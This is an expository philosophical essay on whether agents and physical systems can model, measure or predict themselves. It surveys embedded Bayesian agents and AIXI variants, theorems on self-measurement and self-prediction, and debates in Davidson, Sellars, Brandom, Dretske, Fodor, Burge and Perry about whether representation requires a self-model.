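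Embedded Bayesian agents follow a version of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that my choice doesn't affect my twin's, so I give up 1 by cooperating whatever my twin does. Meulemans and colleagues say they chose the evidential rule partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation. The example therefore shows what self-inclusion makes possible under that rule, but gives no independent reason to adopt it.

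### Does a system have to include itself?

Including itself in what it observes often doesn't change how a system behaves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's starting beliefs treat its own policy and its environment as independent, it behaves the same as an agent that leaves itself out. A thermostat that predicts its own commands, for example, learns nothing about the weather from them. When planning optimally, an embedded agent never uses its predictions of its own actions. Any difference in its behaviour comes from treating those actions as evidence about everything else.

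The case for a system including itself in its model is stronger when other agents are predicting it. To predict them, it has to consider what they expect it to do, and Meulemans and colleagues give this as a reason for an agent to model itself as part of the world. But they also report that reflective oracles had already solved the grain-of-truth problem for agents that leave themselves out of their models. Such an agent can treat the other players as programs in its environment, and their expectations about it as part of those programs. It needs to represent what others believe about it, which is not the same as having a belief about itself.

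Even the cooperation between twins doesn't strictly require inclusion. Suppose an agent considers only environments, including one in which the other player automatically copies the agent's move. If the agent gives this world a starting probability of *α*, it ends up cooperating under the same condition on *α* as before, except in the borderline case. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice *causes* the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues object that a high starting probability for the copying world is hard to justify. By contrast, a world with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two different programs, so a preference for simplicity favours twins.

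The two agents behave alike, but only one is right about why cooperation works. A test of behaviour alone would not detect this difference, which matters a great deal to whether either agent knows what will happen.

An agent that leaves itself out of its model of the universe can also learn more slowly. Suppose a policy has a starting probability of 1 in 1,024, and an embedded agent gives even odds that the other player is its twin. The agent then gives a probability of about 1 in 2,048 to the universe in which both players follow that policy. By a standard theorem, its total expected prediction error is at most about 11 bits, where a bit is the information in one fair coin toss. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the other player has to learn the policy once for each, and its limit is 20 bits.

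These figures are upper limits, and the actual errors may be much closer together. Meulemans and colleagues note that some sets of beliefs that strongly link agent and environment lead to exactly the same predictions as unlinked ones. The embedded agent predicts at least as well as its counterpart on average across the universes it considers possible, weighted by its starting beliefs. It may do worse in a particular universe, especially if the other agents are less like it than it expected.

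Most systems do not need to include themselves in what they observe. A system gains from doing so when the rest of the world depends on what kind of system it is, and not just on what it does. The clearest case is a world that contains copies of the system. In other cases, a good model of the environment can serve the same purpose.

### When predicting oneself goes wrong

Carelessly including a system in its own model can be worse than leaving it out. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its own model, called joint AIXI, which treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicts all of it with one universal model based on the same broad class of programs.

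One test of the joint model uses an extremely simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint model assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls towards zero. In ordinary AIXI's model, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, whatever the actions, because one of the hypotheses is the copying environment itself. The joint model weights its hypotheses by how well they predict actions as well as percepts, so a sequence of actions that no program could generate can disrupt its beliefs about even this simple rule.

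Part of the problem can be fixed simply by rescaling the joint model's probabilities so that they add up to one. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than one, because some programs stop or run forever without producing another symbol. The rescaled model learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

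Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose the sequences that mislead its model, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They had to consider the worst case because joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth, meaning that its policy lies outside its own class of hypotheses. The convergence theorem for embedded Bayesian agents assumes a grain of truth, so their result is compatible with it.

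Yet a grain of truth does not guarantee good decisions. Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead and predicts its own behaviour after that. Catt and colleagues had proved that it comes to act as well as an optimal planner, provided that taking an unusual action would not make its predicted later behaviour much worse. They conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses meet this condition. Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture by constructing a computable environment, and a way of measuring simplicity, for which Self-AIXI never learns to act optimally by its own standards. Their proof covers embedded agents that look any fixed number of steps ahead, but agents that look further ahead as time passes avoid the problem.

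Looking further ahead doesn't correct every false belief, however. An agent may be convinced that any departure from its usual behaviour would bring disaster, so it never tries one and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in their general setting, suitable beliefs of this kind can sustain any combination of deterministic policies, however bad. Every agent still correctly predicts all its own actions and observations.

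## Physical limits on an observer measuring itself

Kleene's construction gives a program its own source code, whereas a physical observer has to get its information by interacting with things and store it in its own body. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, traces the resulting worry to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour.

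### A part cannot record every state of the whole

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or randomly.

A small heating system shows why. Its valve either works or sticks, and its warning lamp is either on or off, so the system has four states. The lamp is the observer, and an engineer has wired it to come on when the valve sticks.

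| | Valve works | Valve is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| **Lamp off** | all well | missed fault |
| **Lamp on** | false alarm | correct alarm |

The lamp has only two states, so it can distinguish the top row from the bottom row but not the left column from the right. Its state is the same for a correct alarm and a false alarm. An inspector who looks at both the lamp and the valve can tell all four cases apart. A second lamp that lights when the first is wrong would help the inspector, but the system would then have eight states, while the two lamps together would have only four.

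The argument assumes that the observer records its result in its own state, and that the whole has at least two states that differ only outside the observer. In *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), such a pair exists whenever the rest of the system is not trivial. In the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying) than the whole. The second assumption would fail if the laws of nature ruled out missed faults and false alarms, because the heating system would then have only two states and the lamp would distinguish them perfectly.

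A finite observer cannot avoid this limit by measuring itself in stages, because it has to store the earlier results while it collects the later ones. Gentler measurement does not avoid the limit either, since the argument does not depend on measurement disturbing anything.

Breuer draws a corollary about quantum correlations. Physicists can prepare two particles so that a certain measurement always gives opposite results on them, or so that it always gives matching results. Either particle taken alone behaves the same way in both cases, with even odds for each result. An observer in the position of one particle could not tell from its own state how it was correlated with the other. The same limit applies to the lamp, which carries information about the valve only if the two are correlated, because its own state does not show whether they are.

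So far this limit applies only to knowing the whole, so it doesn't rule out the lamp "knowing" whether it is on. It becomes a limit on self-knowledge when only part of a device does the monitoring. Suppose a self-checking thermostat has 20 two-valued parts, three of which form its fault monitor. The thermostat has 1,048,576 states, but the monitor can sort them into at most eight groups. Counting the whole thermostat as its own monitor would distinguish every state, but only in the sense that a rock is a perfect record of itself. Such a record is not a representation, because it can never be wrong.

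### Observing one's own accuracy

Breuer's theorem leaves open whether an observer could check any *single* fact about itself. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that an observer cannot check some of its own properties, including some "classical" ones, for which a test has a predetermined answer.

In Aerts's model, an observer examines a system and ends up in a state that indicates yes or no. The answer depends on the state of the system and on the observer's prior state, including its set-up. A set-up is *perfect* for a classical property if it gives the right answer whatever state the system is in. Without this requirement, a lamp that is permanently on would count as perfect whenever the correct answer was yes. The observer must also be able to reverse its set-up so that every yes becomes a no.

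A simple property, *D*, illustrates the impossibility. The observer has *D* in a given state if it answers no when it examines a copy of itself in the same state. An engineer can test for *D* by putting two copies in that state, letting one examine the other, and reading the answer. Now suppose that the observer has a state *d* in which it detects *D* perfectly, answering yes about a copy exactly when the copy has *D*. If the copy is also in state *d*, the observer must answer yes if and only if it answers no. This is a contradiction, so no such state exists and the observer cannot detect *D* perfectly. The proof is Cantor's diagonal argument with states of the observer in place of names.

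Aerts's own proof concerns a more interesting property, accuracy itself. Aerts concludes that an observer who perfectly observes one of its own classical properties cannot also perfectly observe that it does so. The proof is less convincing than the conclusion drawn from *D*, because at one step Aerts infers that a state is accurate about the original property from the fact that it is accurate about its accuracy, without showing that the second implies the first.

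Either way, the result concerns only perfect observers. Aerts grants that real observers can succeed with high probability for many properties. He also grants that a second observer can establish whether the first was perfect, though the same question then arises about the second.

Aerts also remarks that all observation is self-observation, because a detector responds to changes in its own state. If this were right, limits on self-observation would apply to all observation. But the remark confuses what carries a reading with what the reading is about. When a thermostat's metal strip bends, the change is in the thermostat, but it serves as a sign of the room's temperature for controlling the furnace.

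### Predicting one's own answer

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) treats observation, prediction and memory together. An *inference device* consists of two functions on the set of all possible histories of the universe. For each history, the setup function gives how the device starts out, including the question put to it, and the conclusion function gives its final answer, yes or no. For a weather computer, the setup includes its data, its program and a question such as "Will it rain tomorrow?"

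A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, the device has a setup for which its answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" is correct in every history that contains that setup.

Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer some yes-or-no quantity. One example is the opposite of the device's own conclusion. To answer correctly whether this quantity is "yes", the device would need a setup under which its conclusion always equals its own opposite, which is impossible.

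The proof doesn't rely on any laws of physics, so it applies even to a universe without chaos or quantum randomness and to a device with unlimited computing power. It doesn't rely on time either, so the device would fail even if it could wait until after the event. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", to hold that someone who knew enough about the present could unerringly predict the future. Except in very small cases, though, a different device could infer the quantity that the first one misses.

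Wolpert's definition covers both a scientist with an instrument and hardware without a scientist. The same theorem applies to a physicist and a warning lamp, so being subject to it cannot be what makes either of them a knower.

In Ismael's concrete version, a computer holds a vast store of facts and answers any factual question on its screen. Someone asks whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong because the answer was not "no". If it displays "no", it is wrong because the answer was "no". Yet the question concerns an ordinary physical event, and any other computer could answer it correctly. If the computer is asked instead whether its answer will be "yes", it cannot be wrong. Ismael calls both cases interference, meaning that giving the answer changes the fact it describes. Forbidding the question doesn't remove the difficulty, because questions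 about a recording of the screen, or about people's reports of what they saw on it, raise the same problem.

The same thing happens when people predict what they will do. Ismael imagines someone who deliberates all night over a big decision and settles on the conservative choice. When her partner says he knew she would do that, she angrily does the opposite. An agent can treat any prediction of her act as a reason to act otherwise, right up to the moment of acting. Ismael argues that the agent therefore cannot know the future in advance, however much information she has, and that this is why the future seems open to her. This explanation is compatible with deterministic laws. A physicist who predicts the agent from outside does not face this obstacle, provided the prediction is kept from her.

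An agent that can defy predictions may still fulfil some of them. Someone who hears that she will eat lunch today will probably eat lunch. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues learn the correct probabilities of their own actions, provided that their prior beliefs contain a grain of truth. Wolpert rejects an older claim that no prediction of a person's future can account for the effect of her learning it. He points to control theory, where engineers routinely design systems that adapt to what they learn. A prediction can be announced and still be correct if it is a fixed point, meaning that the agent's response to it makes it true. Ismael's argument shows that such a prediction is not guaranteed to exist. This explains why an agent who is still deciding cannot simply look up what she will do, but it leaves open the possibility that she sometimes knows.

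A system can defy predictions without having much of a mind. Ismael offers $10,000 for a $1 stake to anyone who can predict the position of a switch, provided they reveal the prediction to the switch, which then does the opposite. The switch defeats every prediction without representing itself. Ismael holds that intelligent agency consists in realising that one's actions affect the domain one represents, and in exploiting those effects. Unlike the switch, a person who keeps a promise because she foresees how her own resentment would affect a friendship has to represent her own states among the causes of what happens.

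### The boundary theorem

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) present the most ambitious of these results in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. They ask how far any finite physical system can observe, represent and control its own internal processes. They use "representation" to mean a description in ordinary, classical data.

They divide a finite world into a system and its environment, and assume the two interact so weakly that most of each takes no direct part in the interaction. They also assume the two are not entangled, so that each has a definite state of its own. Everything that passes between the system and its environment then crosses a boundary, which they model as an array of *N* quantum bits. One side sets the bits and the other reads them, then the two sides swap roles, so no exchange can carry more than *N* bits. The boundary is a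 mathematical construct and need not coincide with a physical surface such as a skin or a casing.

A bit on the boundary means nothing without a standard of comparison, just as measuring a length requires something like a metre stick. The system has to build this standard, called a reference frame, out of its own parts. Fields and colleagues represent each frame as a hierarchy of classifiers. The lowest classifiers sort bits from the boundary, higher ones combine the results, and the links between them enforce logical consistency. Each frame reads only some of the boundary's bits, say *m* of them, and these form its sector.

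A frame is bigger than the sector it reads. In the simplest case, the frame is a weighted binary decision tree, and the number of two-valued parts it needs to read *m* bits grows as *m*² log₂ *m*. Ignoring constant factors, a frame that reads eight bits needs 64 × 3, or 192, parts.

Their theorem has four clauses:

1. A system cannot use a frame to determine that frame's own size, the size of its sector, or its complete input-output function.
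2. A system cannot use a frame to determine these things for any of its other frames.
3. A system cannot use a frame to determine the size or function of any frame in another system, up to and including its whole environment.
4. If a system has two separate components, neither can use its own frames to determine the size or function of a frame in the other.

The first clause follows from counting bits. A frame that reads *m* bits has too few to count its own parts, which number more than *m*. It would have to specify its own structure to specify the size of its sector, and it would have to know that size to specify its function. The second clause holds because a frame cannot read all the bits in another frame's sector. The third and fourth hold because the inner workings of another system or component lie on the far side of the boundary.

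It follows that a system's supervising component cannot deliberately switch another component from one particular frame to another, because it cannot tell which frame the other component is using. It can detect statistically that the other component's behaviour changes with context, but it cannot determine what counts as a context for that component. Some inputs will always be unpredictable, however many supervising layers a designer adds. If a system predicted its environment perfectly, the two would be entangled and no longer separate.

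The bit-counting argument is less decisive than it looks. The number 192 takes eight binary digits, so a frame that reads eight bits has room for the number of its own parts. The problem is access, because the frame reads its boundary, which may carry no information about how the frame works. The claim about the complete function is stronger. Eight bits have 256 possible values, so a full table of yes-or-no verdicts has 256 entries. A short rule might summarize the table, but a system that has seen only some of the entries cannot establish that the rule fits the rest.

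Fields and colleagues also appeal to Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of tests can determine what a sealed box does. A box that has behaved the same way for a thousand presses of a button may contain a counter that changes its behaviour at the next press. We can rule this out if we know a limit on the number of internal states, because a deterministic box with ten states cannot count to a thousand. According to the first clause, a system cannot discover that limit by observing itself, but its manufacturer could supply it.

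A manufacturer could also store a complete circuit diagram in the system's memory, much as Kleene's construction gives a program its own code. Fields and colleagues reply with Rice's theorem, by which no general method can work out from a program's text what function it computes. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, not the finite systems their own theorem covers. With the diagram of an eight-bit frame, one can work out all 256 verdicts. For a 300-bit frame the obstacle is practical, because the frame has more possible inputs than the observable universe has atoms.

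### Is self-knowledge confabulation?

Fields and colleagues conclude from this theorem that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", in people and in every other system. To confabulate is to make up an account and sincerely believe it. The theorem shows that a system's model of itself is incomplete and that the system cannot fully verify it, but neither limit means that the model is made up. For example, a thermometer that reads to the nearest degree omits detail, but its reading is still a measurement of the temperature.

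The argument also gives no special reason to distrust introspection, because it would count equally against all knowledge. The third clause places the same limits on what a system can learn about anything else, and Fields and colleagues stress that models of oneself *are* models of something else, because one component models another. If these limits made self-knowledge confabulation, they would make knowledge of tables, planets and other people confabulation too. The evidence that people invent explanations of their own behaviour comes from psychological experiments, which do not depend on the theorem.

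Fields and colleagues grant that systems can have models of themselves, and that a supervising component can use its model of another component to influence that component. They insist only that such models are heuristic, that a system learns them under supervision from its environment, and that the system cannot test them by observation.

The claim about testing is too strong, because one failed prediction is enough to show that something is wrong, even if the complete function of the thing modelled is unknown. The self-checking thermostat's model fails such a test when the device calls for heat and the reading does not change, although the device needs its spare sensor to narrow down the cause. Scientists test their theories of other things in the same piecemeal way.

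In one example, Fields and colleagues claim more than the theorem supports. An artificial neural network, which learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, has a training mode and a working mode, and a control bit selects between them. They argue that no such network can represent to itself which mode it is in, and that even feeding it the control bit would have no effect because the bit never changes within a mode. But the bit is always 1 in training and always 0 at work, so its value distinguishes the two modes. A network given the bit would have one correct and useful fact about itself, though it would still have no information about its own architecture.

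### Coarse self-models

A self-model can be useful even if it leaves out nearly everything. Fields and colleagues note that a rough model of where its own body ends helps an organism estimate which parts of the world it can control directly, and tell whether it or a parasite caused an event. An immune system needs even less detail, since it attacks whatever it recognises as foreign and treats the rest as self. Coarse descriptions also help organisms cooperate by compressing many internal events into a few that others can act on.

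A small monitor can detect some faults in a much larger system. Suppose a computer memory has 20 two-valued cells, and an engineer adds one more, set so that the total number of 1s is even. If a fault later flips any one of the 21 cells, the total becomes odd, and a check reveals the fault. With one bit of output, the check sorts more than two million possible states into the two groups needed to detect such a fault. It cannot show which cell changed, and it misses a fault that flips two cells at once.

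A check can also locate the fault if it uses five added cells instead of one, each covering a different selection of the others. Richard Hamming devised codes of this kind around 1950. The memory now has 25 cells and 33,554,432 possible states, but the check outputs five bits, so it has only 32 possible results. It needs 26 of them, one for "no fault" and one for each cell that might have flipped. The added cells are among the 25, so the check can find a fault even in the cells it relies on. This works only on the assumption that at most one cell has flipped, which the check cannot confirm. If two cells flip, the check will either point to a third, sound cell or return one of the six unused results.

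## Arguments over whether representation requires self-representation

Some philosophers have argued that a creature with no concept of belief has no beliefs, or that a speaker who doesn't know how reliable her reports are has no knowledge to report. If a requirement like this held for all representation, a plain thermostat would only transduce, and self-reference would distinguish representing from transducing. However, a computer memory that can check itself for faults mostly stores information about other things, and storing that information does not seem to depend on the check.

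### Davidson's argument from surprise

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In his 1982 essay "Rational Animals" (translated into Bosnian as *Racionalne životinje*), he asks what separates a typical adult from a snail. He answers that the adult has propositional attitudes, such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case.

Davidson begins with a story by Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up into the oak. Malcolm thinks an onlooker would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks which belief this is. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, and a person could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree. The dog's behaviour doesn't show which of these it believes.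 A belief about a tree also needs a background of other beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need water and can burn. Davidson admits that such points only make thought without language look unlikely.

His main argument has two steps: having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language. He supports the first step with an argument about surprise:

1. A creature that has beliefs can be surprised.
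2. To be surprised is to recognise that something one believed was false.
3. That recognition is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief.
4. Therefore a creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.

Suppose Davidson believes there is a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out and finds nothing. To be surprised, he must not only stop believing the coin is there but also be aware of the difference between what he believed before and what he believes now. Davidson requires only that a thinker have the concept of belief. He doesn't claim that all thinking is self-conscious, or that people who believe something always believe that they believe it, so his view avoids an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

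The coin example also exposes a gap in the argument, because it shows that dropping a false belief differs from noticing that it was false. A creature might therefore replace its false beliefs one by one without ever noticing that they were false. Davidson allows that a creature might tell colours and shapes apart, learn skills and respond to new stimuli as it did to old ones. He denies that this amounts to belief, because the creature could do it all without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is the case. But whether belief requires that grasp is what the dispute is about.

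Roskies (2015), in *Davidson's Master Argument*, asks how much the "concept of belief" is supposed to include. On a demanding reading, children have the concept only when they understand that someone else can represent the world wrongly, which many psychologists think happens at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they seem to have beliefs before they have the concept, contrary to Davidson's claim that belief requires it. Some experiments suggest instead that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. In that case, Davidson's other claim fails, because the concept doesn't require language.

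Roskies thinks Davidson intended an undemanding reading of the concept, on which it is just an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Against this version, Roskies cites Karen Wynn's 1992 experiments with five-month-old infants. Wynn put a toy behind a screen, added a second toy and then lowered the screen. The infants looked longer when they saw only one toy than when they saw two. Roskies counts this as surprise, and notes that nonhuman primates also look longer when something violates their expectations.

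These experiments are better evidence against the language step than for the claim that infants have a concept of belief. They show that something in the infant registers a mismatch between what it expected and what it sees, but the self-checking thermostat registers mismatches too. If that were enough for a concept of belief, having the concept would not distinguish believers from devices. If more is needed, looking times don't show whether infants have the concept. According to Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, Davidson seems to have dropped the appeal to surprise in later papers and relied on the concept of belief directly.

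### Learning what a mistake is

Davidson's second step depends on what he calls triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates it with two monkeys that lions prey on. In poor light, one responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other now has an example of a wrong response, and the two might develop a way of marking such errors. A lone monkey could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but could never recognise it as a mistake. Davidson concedes that he doesn't know how to prove that communication is the only way to acquire the idea of a mistake. Roskies objects that a monkey must treat its companion as part of an external world before the companion can serve as a check.

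The self-checking thermostat appears not to need a companion, since its second sensor exposes errors in the first. Davidson would reply to such cases that correcting behaviour is different from understanding that it was incorrect. In a passage quoted by Couto, Davidson compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow: "neither apparatus nor organism masters a concept in the process."

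He makes a related point about a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knows no engineering may have no better explanation of its path than that it wants to destroy the aeroplane. This person would be justified but wrong, because the missile's movements result from what its designers wanted and believed.

Couto concludes that Davidson was a sceptic about animal thought, who held only that we could never confirm it. This reading fits Davidson's admission that his argument is incomplete, but it fits less well with a footnote in "Rational Animals". There he mentions lecturing under the title "Why Animals Can't Think" and says the essay defends the same view, that only creatures with language can think.

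Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't make self-modelling the threshold for belief. He requires a believer to have the concept of belief, which applies to other people's beliefs as well as one's own, and on his account a person acquires it by communicating with others. A device that monitored only its own states, however thoroughly, would not have that concept.

### Parrots, thermostats and reasons

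The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and his interpreter Robert Brandom draw a line in a similar place for a different reason. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, points out that a piece of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting in some and not in others. Thermostats and land mines also respond reliably to differences in the world. So does a parrot that someone has trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom's argument that the parrot still doesn't classify anything as red runs as follows:

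1. Applying a concept takes more than a reliable response. It also requires a practical grasp of what follows from the response, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out.
2. The parrot doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured", as following from "scarlet" or as excluding "green".
3. Therefore the parrot does not apply the concept of red.

A genuine observer also endorses what she says, committing herself to a claim that others can ask her to defend and that she can use to defend further claims. Brandom calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons.

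Taking part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons is different from having a self-model. A speaker can defend "The tie is red" by pointing out that it is scarlet, without mentioning her own classifying. A thermostat that checks its own sensor has a self-model, but it cannot defend its classifications. One could object that its "sensor faulty" state counts against "too cold", much as one claim counts against another. Brandom could reply that an engineer built that connection and the thermostat has endorsed neither classification.

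Still, a speaker who kept no track of her own claims could hardly notice when they conflicted. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes speakers as keeping score of what they and others are committed to. This gives each speaker a self-model at least as rich as the logging thermostat's record of its commands, but her own claims are only part of the score she has to keep.

Sellars comes closer to requiring self-monitoring, although he requires it for knowledge. His 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" rejects what he calls the "thermometer view". On that view, "This is green" expresses knowledge whenever it comes from a reliable habit of saying so in front of green things. Sellars argues:

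1. A report expresses knowledge only if it has authority. For "This is green", this means that one can infer from the report that something green is there.
2. The speaker must recognise this authority.
3. To recognise it, she must know that such reports are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions.
4. Therefore nobody can know by observation that something is green without also knowing something about the reliability of such reports.

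This seems to lead to a regress, because she would have to learn about that reliability from earlier observations. Sellars replies that she only needs to know *now* that her earlier reports accompanied green things, and didn't need to know it at the time. A child can therefore make correct reports before any of them express knowledge. A defender of the thermometer view would reject the second premise, arguing that a reliable report can express knowledge even if the speaker can't vouch for it. The argument also doesn't show that a state must meet this standard to represent something, since false beliefs represent the world without being knowledge.

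Sellars's story of a tie-seller called John, which Brandom retells, shows what monitoring adds. John can reliably tell green from blue until someone installs electric lights in the shop. Under these lights he calls some ties green that are blue in daylight. He learns to say that he would call a tie green if he didn't know that the lighting made him unreliable, and later shortens this to "It looks green." The long version puts self-monitoring into words, since John still has the same response but judges that it may be wrong and withholds his endorsement. On Brandom's account, the short version only withholds endorsement from "It is green" and doesn't report anything about John. In the story, John can already apply colour concepts before he learns to discount his own responses, and monitoring makes him more careful in applying them.

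### Misrepresentation without a self-model

For Fred Dretske, the difference between carrying information and representing lies in having a function. Metzinger (2019), in *Dretske on transparency*, quotes his thesis that "All representational facts are facts about informational functions." His case, a version of teleosemantics, has three steps:

1. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.
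2. It misrepresents the world when it fails to perform that function.
3. Evolution, learning or design can give a state such a function without giving the system any representation of itself, so misrepresentation does not require a self-model.

It is hard to say which function a state has. In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", Dretske discusses sea bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them downwards in the northern hemisphere, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into the toxic water. If the magnets' function is to indicate water without oxygen, they have misrepresented where it is. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly, even though the bacteria die.

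Dretske concluded that clear cases of misrepresentation need a more complicated creature, one that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. Suppose an animal recognises a predator by its shape or its smell, and later learns to recognise its call. It becomes implausible to explain away an apparent error by saying that the animal's internal state only ever meant "this shape or this smell", because the list of signs keeps growing while the state keeps doing the same job. The added complexity is in how the animal detects the predator, so the animal still needs no model of itself.

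Dretske also distinguished functions that a designer assigns from functions that an animal acquires by learning. People gave the thermostat, its fault detector and the missile their functions.

Dretske held that self-knowledge depends on representing the world first. He compared introspection to learning a fact about one thing by perceiving another, as when a driver learns from the gauge how much petrol is left. Someone who sees a blue object can likewise come to believe that she is having an experience of blue, without an inner scanner that perceives the experience. Metzinger thinks this model is untenable as it stands, citing Andreas Kemmerling's objection that nothing can naturally represent a fact and, at the same time, naturally represent the representation of that fact. The objection applies to Dretske's theory of introspection, and Dretske's account of how ordinary states misrepresent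 could survive it.

Jerry Fodor was worried about a slippery slope. If we explain people's behaviour by their mental representations, what stops us from doing the same for a paramecium, a single-celled organism that responds to light, or for a thermostat? His answer, in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The paramecium responds only to properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light. A law linking light to movement explains what it does.
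2. People also respond selectively to properties that figure in no law. Being a crumpled shirt is one example, since there are no laws about crumpled shirts as such.
3. No sensor can detect such a property directly. People have to infer it from properties that their sensors do detect.
4. Inference requires representations, so people need mental representations and paramecia do not.

People infer from patterns of light that they are seeing a shirt, and this inference need not refer to the person making it. But Fodor's test is hard to apply. A vending machine accepts legal coins, and the laws of nature don't refer to legal coins any more than they refer to shirts. Fodor could reply that the machine responds only to size and weight, since it would also accept a metal disc that matched a real coin. But people judge shirts by their appearance and would also accept a good enough imitation. The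 difference must therefore lie in how people get from appearance to judgment, and the test assumes that they do so by inference.

Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, proposes a different starting point for cognition: the ability to take the world to be a certain way, whether or not it is that way, and to act accordingly. Simple organisms instead respond directly to what their surroundings offer. This account also allows for error without a self-model.

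### Perceptual constancy

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that philosophers such as Davidson and Sellars set the requirements for representing an objective world far too high, and that accounts based on biological function set them too low. A biological function concerns what is useful to the organism, and usefulness differs from accuracy. An animal may survive by fleeing from every shadow, though predators cast few of them. Burge instead looks for states whose explanation depends on whether they are accurate, and finds them in perceptual constancy, the capacity to perceive a property as the same while the stimulation it causes varies.

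Lightness is a good example. Suppose a sheet of white paper reflects 80 per cent of the light that falls on it, and a lump of coal reflects 5 per cent. The paper lies in shade, where it receives 100 units of light, and the coal lies in the sun, where it receives 2,000. The paper sends 80 units towards the eye and the coal sends 100. A light meter would give a higher reading for the coal, yet the paper looks white and the coal looks black.

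A visual system can achieve this by comparing each object with its surroundings. If the paper and the coal lie on a pavement that reflects 40 per cent of the light, the pavement sends 40 units from the shade and 800 from the sun. The paper in the shade is then twice as bright as the pavement around it, and the coal in the sun is one eighth as bright. If someone moves the coal into the shade, it sends only 5 units, but the pavement around it sends 40, so the ratio is still one eighth. The ratio therefore depends on how much of the light the coal and the pavement each reflect, however bright that light is.

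The same method can produce errors. In 1929 Adhémar Gelb described how a black disc looks white, or nearly white, when a hidden lamp lights only the disc. If someone holds a piece of white paper beside it in the beam, the disc looks black or dark grey. When the paper is removed, the disc looks white again, even to a viewer who knows how the trick works. The viewer's perceptual state misrepresents the disc as white. To explain this error we have to mention the lamp, the disc and the lack of other lit surfaces, but not any representation the viewer has of herself. Burge argues that constancy is enough for perceptual representation and that constancies of this kind work without a self-model, so representation does not require one.

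Some other constancies do use information about the perceiver. When we move our eyes, the image shifts across the retina but the room appears to stay still. One explanation is that the brain uses an efference copy, a copy of the motor command, to predict the shift and discount it. If we push gently on the side of an eyeball, the room seems to jump, because the eye has moved without the usual command.

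A thermostat could do something similar. Suppose its sensor sits beside a radiator and reads 4 degrees too high whenever the heating is on. A reading of 22 then means the room is at 22 degrees if the heating is off and 18 if it is on. A thermostat that logged its own commands could distinguish the two cases and correct the reading. Without the log, which would be a self-model in the minimal sense, it could not. Self-modelling can therefore be necessary for representing some things in systems whose own activity affects their inputs, though the black disc shows that it isn't necessary for representation in general.

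Critics can ask whether the corrected thermostat now perceives the room's temperature. Burge ties perception to activities of the whole animal, such as feeding and navigating, and a thermostat has none. He attributes perception to bees and jumping spiders, which engage in such activities. But neither this condition nor constancy requires a concept of belief. Burge gives thinking about one's own beliefs a role in critical reasoning, which he treats as an ability beyond perception.

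### What Perry's shopper learns

A creature that can represent the world without representing itself may lack something important. In a 1979 paper, the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with a torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, until he realised that he was that shopper. He then stopped following the trail and rearranged the torn sack in his trolley.

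Perry had represented the situation correctly from the start. He believed that a certain shopper was making a mess, and the belief was about him. But he lacked the thought "I am making a mess", and no description would have had the same effect. If he had learned that John Perry was making a mess, he would have checked his own trolley only if he also believed that *he* was John Perry.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that the self is not special here. Someone chasing Clark Kent who learns that Superman has gone into the bank will not run to the bank unless she knows they are the same person. Beliefs about one thing under two names often fail to combine, and Perry's shopper may be another such case. A defender of Perry can answer that the shopper's discovery has a particular practical effect, because it connects information about someone in the shop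 with the hands that can reach the sack.

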